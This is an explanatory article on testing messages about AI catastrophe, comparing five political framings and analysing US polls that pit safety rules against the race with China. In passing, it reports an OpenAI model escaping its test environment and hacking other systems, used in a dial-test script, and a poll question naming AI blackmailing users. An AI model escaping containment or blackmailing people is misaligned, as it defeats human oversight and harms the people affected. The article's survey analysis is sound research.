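# Testing national-security and other messages about AI catastrophe

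## The five messages and how they are compared

Message testing means showing people different arguments about the same issue and comparing their responses. Political campaigns and advertisers have long relied on it. Researchers and advocacy groups now use it to find out how best to talk about the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

People who want stronger safeguards on the most capable AI systems disagree about how to describe the danger and whom to address, such as voters, senators or military officers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, in part because people avoid thinking about death. Yet in September 2026 twenty organisations told the leaders of the US Senate that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential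 risks to humanity". In the same letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they also appealed to national security and public safety, and complained of companies "releasing products that endanger users". Because the letter combined these arguments, nobody could tell which one had persuaded a senator who changed their mind after reading it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

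The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. Discussion of AI catastrophe mostly concerns the first two, and it helps to split malfunctions into accidents and loss of control.

A summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, defines misuse as intentionally using an AI system to cause harm or commit crimes. The standard example is using AI to help build a biological weapon. An accident is a failure that nobody intended. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists flawed code and misleading medical advice among the failures of current systems, and adds that people have less chance to intervene when a system acts more autonomously.

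Loss of control means, roughly, that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Politicians sometimes define it much more broadly. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, counts it as a loss-of-control scenario when a system merely "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would include a chatbot ignoring an instruction about its tone.

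The scale of harm varies even more than the cause. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Human extinction would kill more than a hundred million times as many people. Two surveys can therefore both use the word "catastrophe" for very different events.

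### The five framings

A framing presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. Five of them dominate the American debate about AI catastrophe.

National-security framing presents AI as a threat to the country through attack, theft of models, weapons or systems escaping control. For example, *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese AI systems as "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". China-competition framing presents AI as a race that the United States must not lose to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

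Public-safety framing presents AI as a public hazard, like a chemical plant, that needs testing, incident reports and emergency measures. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one such proposal, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Consumer-protection framing presents AI as a product whose makers must meet standards and answer for harm to users, including children. This language now extends to the most powerful models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to place AI firms under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and to let the government block unsafe models.

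Existential-risk framing presents AI as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies used similar framing in an open letter. They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy.

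### Security and the race with China

National-security framing and China-competition framing are easy to confuse because China can appear in both. One way to separate them is to ask whether the message depends on China's AI industry. A warning about falling behind China does, but a warning that terrorists could use a model to build a weapon, or that a model could break into military networks by itself, does not. *Red Lines* is a borderline case because it objects both to what Chinese systems can do and to prices that undercut American firms.

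The distinction matters because a security argument can support restraint, while a race argument supports speed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, a tool of security policy, to restrict foreign nationals' access to two new models from the AI company Anthropic. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Cruz, who argued from the race, wanted fewer rules for the same companies. A race argument can also favour testing, though people dispute what it leads to in practice. Lawfare's contributors write that Washington long treated government testing as the opposite of American AI dominance, and they think this is ending.

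Politicians and executives often combine the two themes. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" from AI, and argued that a pause would give power to adversaries. Abiri, a legal scholar who cites this testimony, thinks combining them does real damage, because once leadership in AI counts as national security, an ordinary choice about regulation becomes a question of national survival, and leniency becomes the only patriotic answer. But some speakers who combine the themes favor restraint. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America would out-compete China "commercially and militarily", but also that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested that a treaty might be necessary.

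The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* combines independent testing of the most advanced models and American leadership in innovation in one security strategy. There is also a tactical reason for such packages. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

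Pollsters can also combine these two meanings of "national security". Suppose 40% of respondents pick "protecting national security" from a list of goals for AI policy. Some may want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and others may want to beat China, but nobody can tell from the answers who meant which.

### Why a framing might change an opinion

The five messages about AI catastrophe are all emphasis framings, meaning that each stresses a different consideration, so someone who responds to one and not another need not be confused. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, where people's opinion can depend on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Equivalency framing instead rewords the same fact. In Druckman's example, people's preferences among policies against a disease depend on whether the description counts lives saved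 or lives lost. An equivalency framing for AI might be "the model passed 99 of 100 safety tests" against "the model failed one safety test in 100".

Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out the mechanism in *Framing Theory* (2007), a review of the field. They treat an attitude as a weighted sum:

A = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v is how well or badly a person thinks a policy does on one consideration, and each w is how much that consideration counts. In a hypothetical example, someone scores government testing of AI at +2 for safety and −1 for keeping ahead of China. If both considerations have a weight of 0.5, the total is +0.5, mild support. If a speech about the race with China moves the weights to 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for China, the total falls to −0.4, mild opposition, even though the person's beliefs about what testing does haven't changed.

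The model also implies that a speaker gains little by stressing a consideration that the listener does not hold or thinks irrelevant. News of a real incident is more than a framing because it can change the v's. For example, people may come to believe that testing does more for safety than they had thought.

### One policy in five versions

Mandatory government testing of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) makes a good test case because Congress is considering it. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI itself had called for evaluation before deployment. By 4 December, there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models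 before deployment. The other two, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations.

The five messages below are illustrations, and no study has tested them. They differ only in their middle sentence. Each opens with "AI researchers warn that an untested AI model could escape human control and kill millions of people" and closes with "Congress should require the government to test the most powerful AI models before companies release them."

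| Framing | Middle sentence |
|---|---|
| National security | It could attack power grids and military networks as a hostile foreign country would. |
| China competition | It could set American companies back and let China take the lead in AI. |
| Public safety | It could overwhelm hospitals and emergency services before anyone had issued a public warning. |
| Consumer protection | It could reach families as a product whose maker never answers for the harm. |
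| Existential risk | It could keep humanity from ever regaining control and could end in human extinction. |

To keep the comparison fair, only the framing varies. All five messages have the same policy, the same length (47 words) and the same kind of speaker (AI researchers), and all say the harm "could" happen rather than "will". If the security message came from a general and the consumer message from a parents' group, a difference in the results might only reflect greater trust in one speaker than the other.

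Severity is harder to hold constant. Four of the messages mention only millions of deaths, while the existential one also mentions extinction, which is part of what makes it existential. If the existential message did best, the reason might be its framing or the larger disaster. A researcher could find out by adding an equally severe security message, such as one about an enemy weapon that could end human life. A version with no middle sentence would also be useful, to test whether any of the framings adds something to the bare warning.

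Because the five messages are matched, they share most of their words, and differences in their effects will probably be small. The matched wording is also unlike the way any real senator or campaigner talks. Testing complete speeches comes closer to real politics but makes it harder to tell why one speech did better.

The consultancy Engagious had this problem when it tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that justified concern about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked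 others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reported a sizeable persuasive effect. This is a good reason to think a concrete incident helps, but it is poor evidence about framing because the speaker and the evidence changed together. The researchers had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and had begun to acknowledge that the danger sounds like science fiction.

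### Four kinds of test

A poll asks a sample of people the same questions to measure how many of them hold a view at a given time. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. This result doesn't show which message would change people's views.

MaxDiff ranks messages by having people repeatedly pick the most and least convincing from small sets. It can also rank issues. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used it to place AI 30th of 40 issues in importance. Because MaxDiff only compares the items on a list with each other, the top item may still be weak.

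In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider as they listen to show which passages they like or dislike. The results help a speechwriter decide what to cut, but a sentence can score well without changing anyone's mind.

A randomised experiment assigns people messages by chance, then compares their answers with those of a control group, which sees no message or an unrelated one. If the sample is large enough, the difference between the groups, called the treatment effect, shows whether the message itself changed people's views, though the change may not last.

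## Polls that name different dangers

Before testing a message, a researcher needs to know what people already fear. Otherwise, the researcher may credit an advertisement about extinction with a worry that viewers had before they saw it. One way to find out is to ask about AI in general, then about particular dangers, and only then show a message. The general question comes first because naming a danger makes people think of it. For the same reason, a careful researcher shuffles the order of the dangers or asks each half of the sample about a different one.

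Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 80% of the 1,397 American adults Quinnipiac University polled in March 2026 were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In September, Quinnipiac's question named a threat to human survival, and 73% were concerned. The polls were six months apart, so the lower figure doesn't show that mentioning survival reduces concern. But existential-risk framing can't be credited with the whole 73%, since most people were already concerned about AI when the question named no danger.

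### Quinnipiac's September poll

The September results appear in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on the 30th. The 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Because "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities, the 38% is probably a better guide than the 73% to how many people take the danger seriously.

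That question doesn't specify how the threat would arise. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. This result is more encouraging for a national-security message about terrorists than for one about a model that escapes by itself. But this was a forced choice, so someone who picked human misuse may be almost as afraid of autonomous agents.

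On policy, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. A question that mentions a downside is usually more informative than one that doesn't, such as Quinnipiac's question on whether guardrails for AI are important (91% said yes). But respondents may not have seen slower development as a downside, because about three quarters of the public wanted it anyway. Given four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A harder test would name a downside that people mind, such as losing ground to China.

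Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This distrust could weaken campaigns that quote those leaders' own warnings, and it fits with the Engagious dial tests, in which such warnings failed to convince conservatives.

### Escape, weapons and jobs

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending on 5 October 2026. The results on jobs and regulation come from *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026), and the result on loss of control comes from a Taiwanese report on the same poll, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026).

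The nearest question about weapons is a year older. On 6–11 September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave as examples developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". The advocacy group Demand Progress published the results in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). The examples combine two different kinds of danger, since a terrorist would have to want the weapon but a model might blackmail someone on its own.

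| Danger named in the question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, only AI in general | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| Threat to human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AI escaping control and endangering humanity's future | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 62% worried |
| Weapons or blackmail | Bullfinch Group, September 2025 | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |
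| Threat to American workers | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 84% see a threat |

The safest comparison in the table is between the two Reuters/Ipsos rows, because the same voters answered both questions. The figure for jobs was 22 points higher than the figure for loss of control. The questions still differ in more than the danger they name, since someone can see AI as a threat to workers in general without being personally worried.

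Comparisons between polls are much weaker. In the Politico poll mentioned earlier, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, the same as the Bullfinch figure on weapons. But one question was about a possibility of destruction and the other was about dangerous uses in the next few years, so the match doesn't mean that Americans fear the two equally. Headlines can blur such differences further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is about the Politico poll, but people can believe that a disaster is possible without being terrified of it.

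In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### Unsafe products and public safety

Questions about regulation and corporate responsibility get some of the highest figures. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, nearly three in four said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). That question is close to a consumer-protection framing. In the October poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

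The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and published the results in October. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

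Human control is the central concern of existential-risk framing. Eight in ten supported it in the AP-NORC poll, more than the 62% who worried about AI escaping control in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The samples differ, but the wording also helps explain the gap. AP-NORC asked about a goal and Reuters/Ipsos asked about a danger, and people can want humans to stay in charge without expecting them to lose control. Campaigners who cite the AP-NORC figure as proof of public fear are therefore misusing it.

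Several polls asked about a regulator. The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), published on 2 October. The word "bipartisan" may have raised that figure. In July, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. A month earlier, 68% backed a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that publishes polling on AI regulation, sponsored that poll.

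In the same month, the institute also gave 1,007 likely voters six forced choices. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that the same option won all six. It would require companies to take safety and security measures against extreme risks, specifically AI creating bioweapons or evading human control. One rival option, which was easy to beat, was no regulation, with all responsibility left to users. Another was a ban on systems above a certain level of power. Because the winning option names both misuse and loss of control, we can't tell from the result which of them people cared about.

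Support for a pause depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures total well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. A year later, Quinnipiac made people choose one option, and only 30% chose to stop. Opinion could have changed between the polls, but the difference in format alone could produce a gap this large.

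### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

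The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Younger people gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%), and climate change came up often. Many objected to the comparison in the statement, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, although some of them feared other harms. A further 22% said AI was not a threat yet, and one of them said Siri couldn't even take down their text messages. About 9% thought AI would stay under human control, and another 9% mentioned its benefits.

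Some of these people might therefore have supported regulation while rejecting the statement. Rethink Priorities suggested that comparisons with other threats could provoke a backlash, but noted that the comments did not prove this, and called for experiments comparing messages that mention extinction with messages that don't. The comments came from an online panel, and the researchers did not weight them to match the population. People may also not know the real reasons for their answers.

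The objection that AI is not yet a threat has probably lost force. By autumn 2026 most people told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and a third of Quinnipiac's respondents feared autonomous agents more than human misuse. The figures of 59% in 2023 and 73% in 2026 don't show growth, because one question was about agreeing on a global priority and the other was about being concerned. Repeated questions are a better guide, and their results are mixed. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely changed (53% said more harm in September). But opposition to the US government using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026, according to 商傳媒.

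### Likelihood and damage

A person who says they are "very concerned" may think a disaster is likely, or unlikely but terrible. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that measured likelihood and severity separately. In October 2023, 396 registered voters and 118 machine-learning researchers rated 18 scenarios, shown in random order. They used one slider, from 0 to 100%, to rate how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two, and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to rate how much it would affect society.

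Both groups rated existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, as much less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. Voters gave higher ratings than the experts for both likelihood and damage. They were also especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, which fits Quinnipiac's result three years later. This suggests that the audience for a message about extinction needs little persuading that extinction would be bad, but more persuading that it could happen.

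Voters who thought misuse was likely also tended to expect geopolitical trouble, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect catastrophe. So a message that mentions only terrorists may also make voters think of other dangers.

The question on cyberattacks described AI reprogramming power grids and military computers, while the one on extinction gave no example of how it might happen, which may have made extinction seem less likely. The expert figures call for even more caution, because the researchers emailed 8,000 people and got 120 participants, who may have been unusually worried or relaxed.

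The survey found that voters wanted slower progress than the experts did. That still looks right, since the 2026 polls show large majorities for slowing down or stopping.

### Concern and salience

Someone can be very concerned about AI and still vote based on grocery prices. The 2026 Blue Rose Research ranking described earlier placed AI only 30th of 40 issues in importance. This is compatible with 73% or 80% being concerned, because people can express concern about any number of issues in a poll, while a ranking measures AI's importance relative to issues like rent and health care.

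In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers and 60% said the same of illegal immigration. This doesn't show that voters care more about AI than about immigration, because the question was only about threats to workers and people may care about immigration for many other reasons. Similarly, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of them would change their vote over it.

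Even voters who wanted to vote based on AI might not know whom to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, most Americans' top issue.

A message test should therefore measure salience separately from concern. A message might not raise concern, because most people were already worried, but still move AI up their list of priorities. It could also raise concern without making AI a higher priority.

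### Agreement is not persuasion

Suppose that 86% of people agree with a message about product standards and 73% agree with one about extinction. The first looks like the better message. Now suppose that a randomised experiment compares their effects on support for mandatory government testing:

| Group (hypothetical) | Agree with the message | Support mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no message | – | 70% |
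| Product-standards message | 86% | 71% |
| Extinction message | 73% | 76% |

The extinction message raised support by six points, while the more popular message raised it by only one. This can happen because most people who agree with a popular message already believed it. Without a control group, pollsters can't distinguish these people from those the message persuaded.

Agreement also depends on the question's format. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads, and a long statement gives respondents several claims to agree or disagree with, as the comments about nuclear war showed.

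Popular policies also leave a message little room to increase support. If 86% already support independent safety standards, a message could add at most 14 points. A tester comparing framings would do better to ask about a policy that divides people, or about how much people would give up for a policy.

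## Polls that set safety against the race with China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that they would let China take the lead. To test whether voters accept this argument, pollsters use forced-choice questions, which make people pick one of two priorities. In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority for U.S. policy on AI development should be. Eighty percent chose careful development, and 19% chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations.

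This result is weaker evidence against China-competition framing than it appears, because the question didn't say that careful development would make the United States lose its lead. People could choose careful development and still expect America to win. Other pollsters have stated the tradeoff more openly, and several of them found smaller majorities.

### How pollsters worded the choice

Gallup asked whether people would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety rules, but didn't mention China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of U.S. adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose to keep the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. Gallup ran the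 survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in technology, so the sponsor's views are unlikely to have inflated support for rules.

The polling firm Change Research has asked about the choice at least twice. In March 2025, 62% of registered voters wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 20% wanted fewer rules (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, Change Research, 2025). In April 2026 the firm named a much more specific risk, asking whether people would want stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still chose the rules. Republican support may have fallen. A majority of Republicans favoured strict rules in 2025, but for 2026 Swartz writes only that more Republicans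 wanted regulation than opposed it, which could mean less than half.

In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the firm Inquire gave likely voters in Iowa and Ohio a similar choice. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 67% in each state chose safety measures. Rob Schmidt, a Republican pollster, owns Inquire, which did not disclose who paid for the poll.

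Quotation marks in the table show a pollster's exact words, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll, sponsor and sample | Option for safety | Rival option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, own poll, 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% to 19% |
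| Gallup with SCSP, 2025, U.S. adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this means reducing those rules | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research, own poll, 23–28 March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI becomes riskier | 62% to 20% |
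| Change Research, own poll, 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China | Less regulation, to protect the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Inquire, sponsor undisclosed, 19–22 October 2026, 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio | Reasonable safety measures, even if the U.S. is not always first in the global AI race | Put innovation first, with fewer rules | Iowa 67% to 24%, Ohio 67% to 26% |

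Small differences in the wording of these options matter. In 2025, Gallup and Change Research gave both options a downside, so respondents who chose speed had to accept weaker rules or more risk. Fox gave neither option a downside. Inquire's wording favored safety, because few people oppose "reasonable" measures and "not always first" is a mild way to describe losing a race.

Later summaries can also change the meaning of a poll question. Swartz describes the downside in the March 2025 poll as American companies becoming less competitive globally, but the option that Change Research published at the time mentioned only slower innovation. Either the firm asked two such questions or Swartz's description is imprecise. Anyone citing the March poll as evidence about the race with China should therefore quote the original wording.

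### Polls in which the race has force

Most Americans care about the U.S. leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. When RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, 72% again answered 6 or higher.

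The matching figures don't show that mentioning China makes no difference, because RAND asked two separate questions, one about importance and one about concern, and did not report assigning the mention of China at random. RAND's conclusion that the public appears to want victory in the race to be a top national priority goes too far, because neither question made people weigh the race against anything else. The response scale also matters. In 2025, 79% told Gallup that having more advanced AI than other countries was important, while 43% called U.S. leadership extremely or very important in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

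RAND found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from attitudes to China rather than from fears about AI. If so, a speaker who mentions China draws on a rivalry the audience already feels, and explaining the technology better may not weaken the message.

A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign seems to point the other way. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported in March that guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that America must lead China in technology. The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations, many of whose members could lose work to AI, so it had a reason to hope for this result. The poll also compared the popularity of the two statements without making people choose between them,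 so someone could agree with both and the pollster wouldn't know which one they would give up.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, is the clearest sign that the race argument can change answers. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%.

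The same people answered both times, so a change of sample can't explain the shift, but the procedure might explain part of it. There was no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Some respondents may also have guessed what the pollster was looking for. They heard no counterargument, such as that safety tests need not slow American companies down, though they probably would in a real debate. The summary gives no date or sample size, but it must be from 2022 or later because it discusses a White House document from that year.

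### Does the majority shrink as the cost rises?

One way to compare these polls is to order them by how explicit their wording is about the downside of choosing safety. If the race argument persuades people, the majority for safety should shrink as the wording becomes more explicit.

A Fox poll from May 2026 provides a baseline because its question mentioned neither a cost nor China. Of 1,002 registered voters, 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

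The share of people who picked neither side ranged from 1% in Fox's December poll to 18% in Change Research's March 2025 poll, so the last column of the table leaves these people out. In the Gallup poll, for example, the safety option won 80 / (80 + 9) = 90% of those who picked a side.

| Stated cost of choosing safety | Poll | Safety | Speed or innovation | Safety's share of those who picked a side |
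|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no mention of China | Fox News, May 2026 | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| None, but the rival option promises a lead over China | Fox News, December 2025 | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Slower AI development | Gallup, 2025 | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Slower innovation | Change Research, March 2025 | 62% | 20% | 76% |
| Not always being first | Inquire, October 2026 | 67% in both states | 24% in Iowa, 26% in Ohio | 74% in Iowa, 72% in Ohio |
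| China may take the lead | Change Research, April 2026 | Majority | – | – |
| China may take the lead, and people have just considered the threat | New Majority Project | 50% | 33% | 60% |

The majority shrinks from 81% to 60%, but not steadily. The two Fox polls used the same method and got the same result, which suggests that merely naming China as a competitor changes few answers. Gallup got a larger majority than Fox even though its question stated a downside, most likely because the alternative it offered, accepting weaker rules on safety and data security, was unattractive. Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, which may have helped because it sounds less drastic than introducing strict new ones.

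Gallup and Change Research named almost the same downside in their questions, but their results were 14 points apart. That gap is two thirds of the drop from the top of the table to the bottom, so differences between the polls that have nothing to do with China could have produced much of the pattern.

The samples are one such difference. Gallup interviewed adults, Fox and Change Research interviewed registered voters, and Inquire interviewed likely voters in two states where Republicans were defending Senate seats. The polls were also taken at different times, and concern about AI may have grown between them. In Fox's own polls, the share of voters who were extremely or very concerned about AI rose from 56% in May 2023 to 63% in December 2025. If concern has grown, a poll from October 2026 could find a large majority for safety despite describing a greater drawback, and an older poll could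 find a small majority for reasons unrelated to its wording. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that trust in AI, by contrast, was still low and had barely changed in June 2026.

The New Majority comparison avoids these problems and has a similar result. Excluding undecided people, the share who favored limits fell from 78% to 60%. Thinking about a Chinese lead seems to reduce support for safeguards, though the drop would probably be smaller in a debate where people hear both sides. On current evidence, a majority still supports safeguards even after thinking about a Chinese lead.

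In a January 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 2,830 likely voters about two bills and gave them arguments for and against each. The first would require safety tests before release, and 76% supported it. Its opponents said it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. The second would protect companies from lawsuits if they ran voluntary tests, and 58% supported it. Its opponents said it could "let China get ahead".

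The bills themselves differed, so the 18-point gap may not be due to China. It is hard to persuade voters who dislike AI companies that those companies should be protected from lawsuits, and in the same poll 68% wanted to hold them legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm. The voters came from ten closely contested House districts, according to AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), so the figures don't describe the whole country.

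A pollster could settle the matter cheaply by changing only the cost. Suppose that 2,000 people answer the same question, but chance decides whether it ends with "even if this slows development" or "even if China takes the lead". Researchers used random assignment in a similar way for an experiment on arms-race messages in 2018. With 1,000 people in each group and about 65% choosing safety, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is

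1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 points. A gap of 10 points would then be good evidence that the prospect of a Chinese lead changes people's choice.

### False trade-offs

Forced-choice questions about AI policy often present options that people could have together. Requiring companies to protect their models from foreign hackers, for example, could reduce the danger of misuse and also help the United States keep its lead. In the January 2026 poll, 68% supported such a rule and 14% opposed it, even though respondents were told that it could slow development. A pollster who presented "security rules" and "staying ahead of China" as alternatives would be asking these people to choose between two effects of the same policy.

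Other questions combined safety and the race in one option. The January poll asked whether people prioritised keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", or giving developers the freedom to innovate. Respondents chose the first by 69% to 21%. Someone who wants strict safeguards could choose it, and so could someone who only wants to beat China. The institute's summary of the result mentioned keeping AI out of enemy hands but left out the strategic advantage. The same poll had better evidence of support for public oversight of AI, which the institute campaigns for, as 81% preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation.

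Mentioning enemies also makes an option more popular. Inquire asked about ten separate safety measures in two states, and keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands was the most popular in both, with 94% support in Iowa and 93% in Ohio. In a forced choice, the side that includes that goal will probably win.

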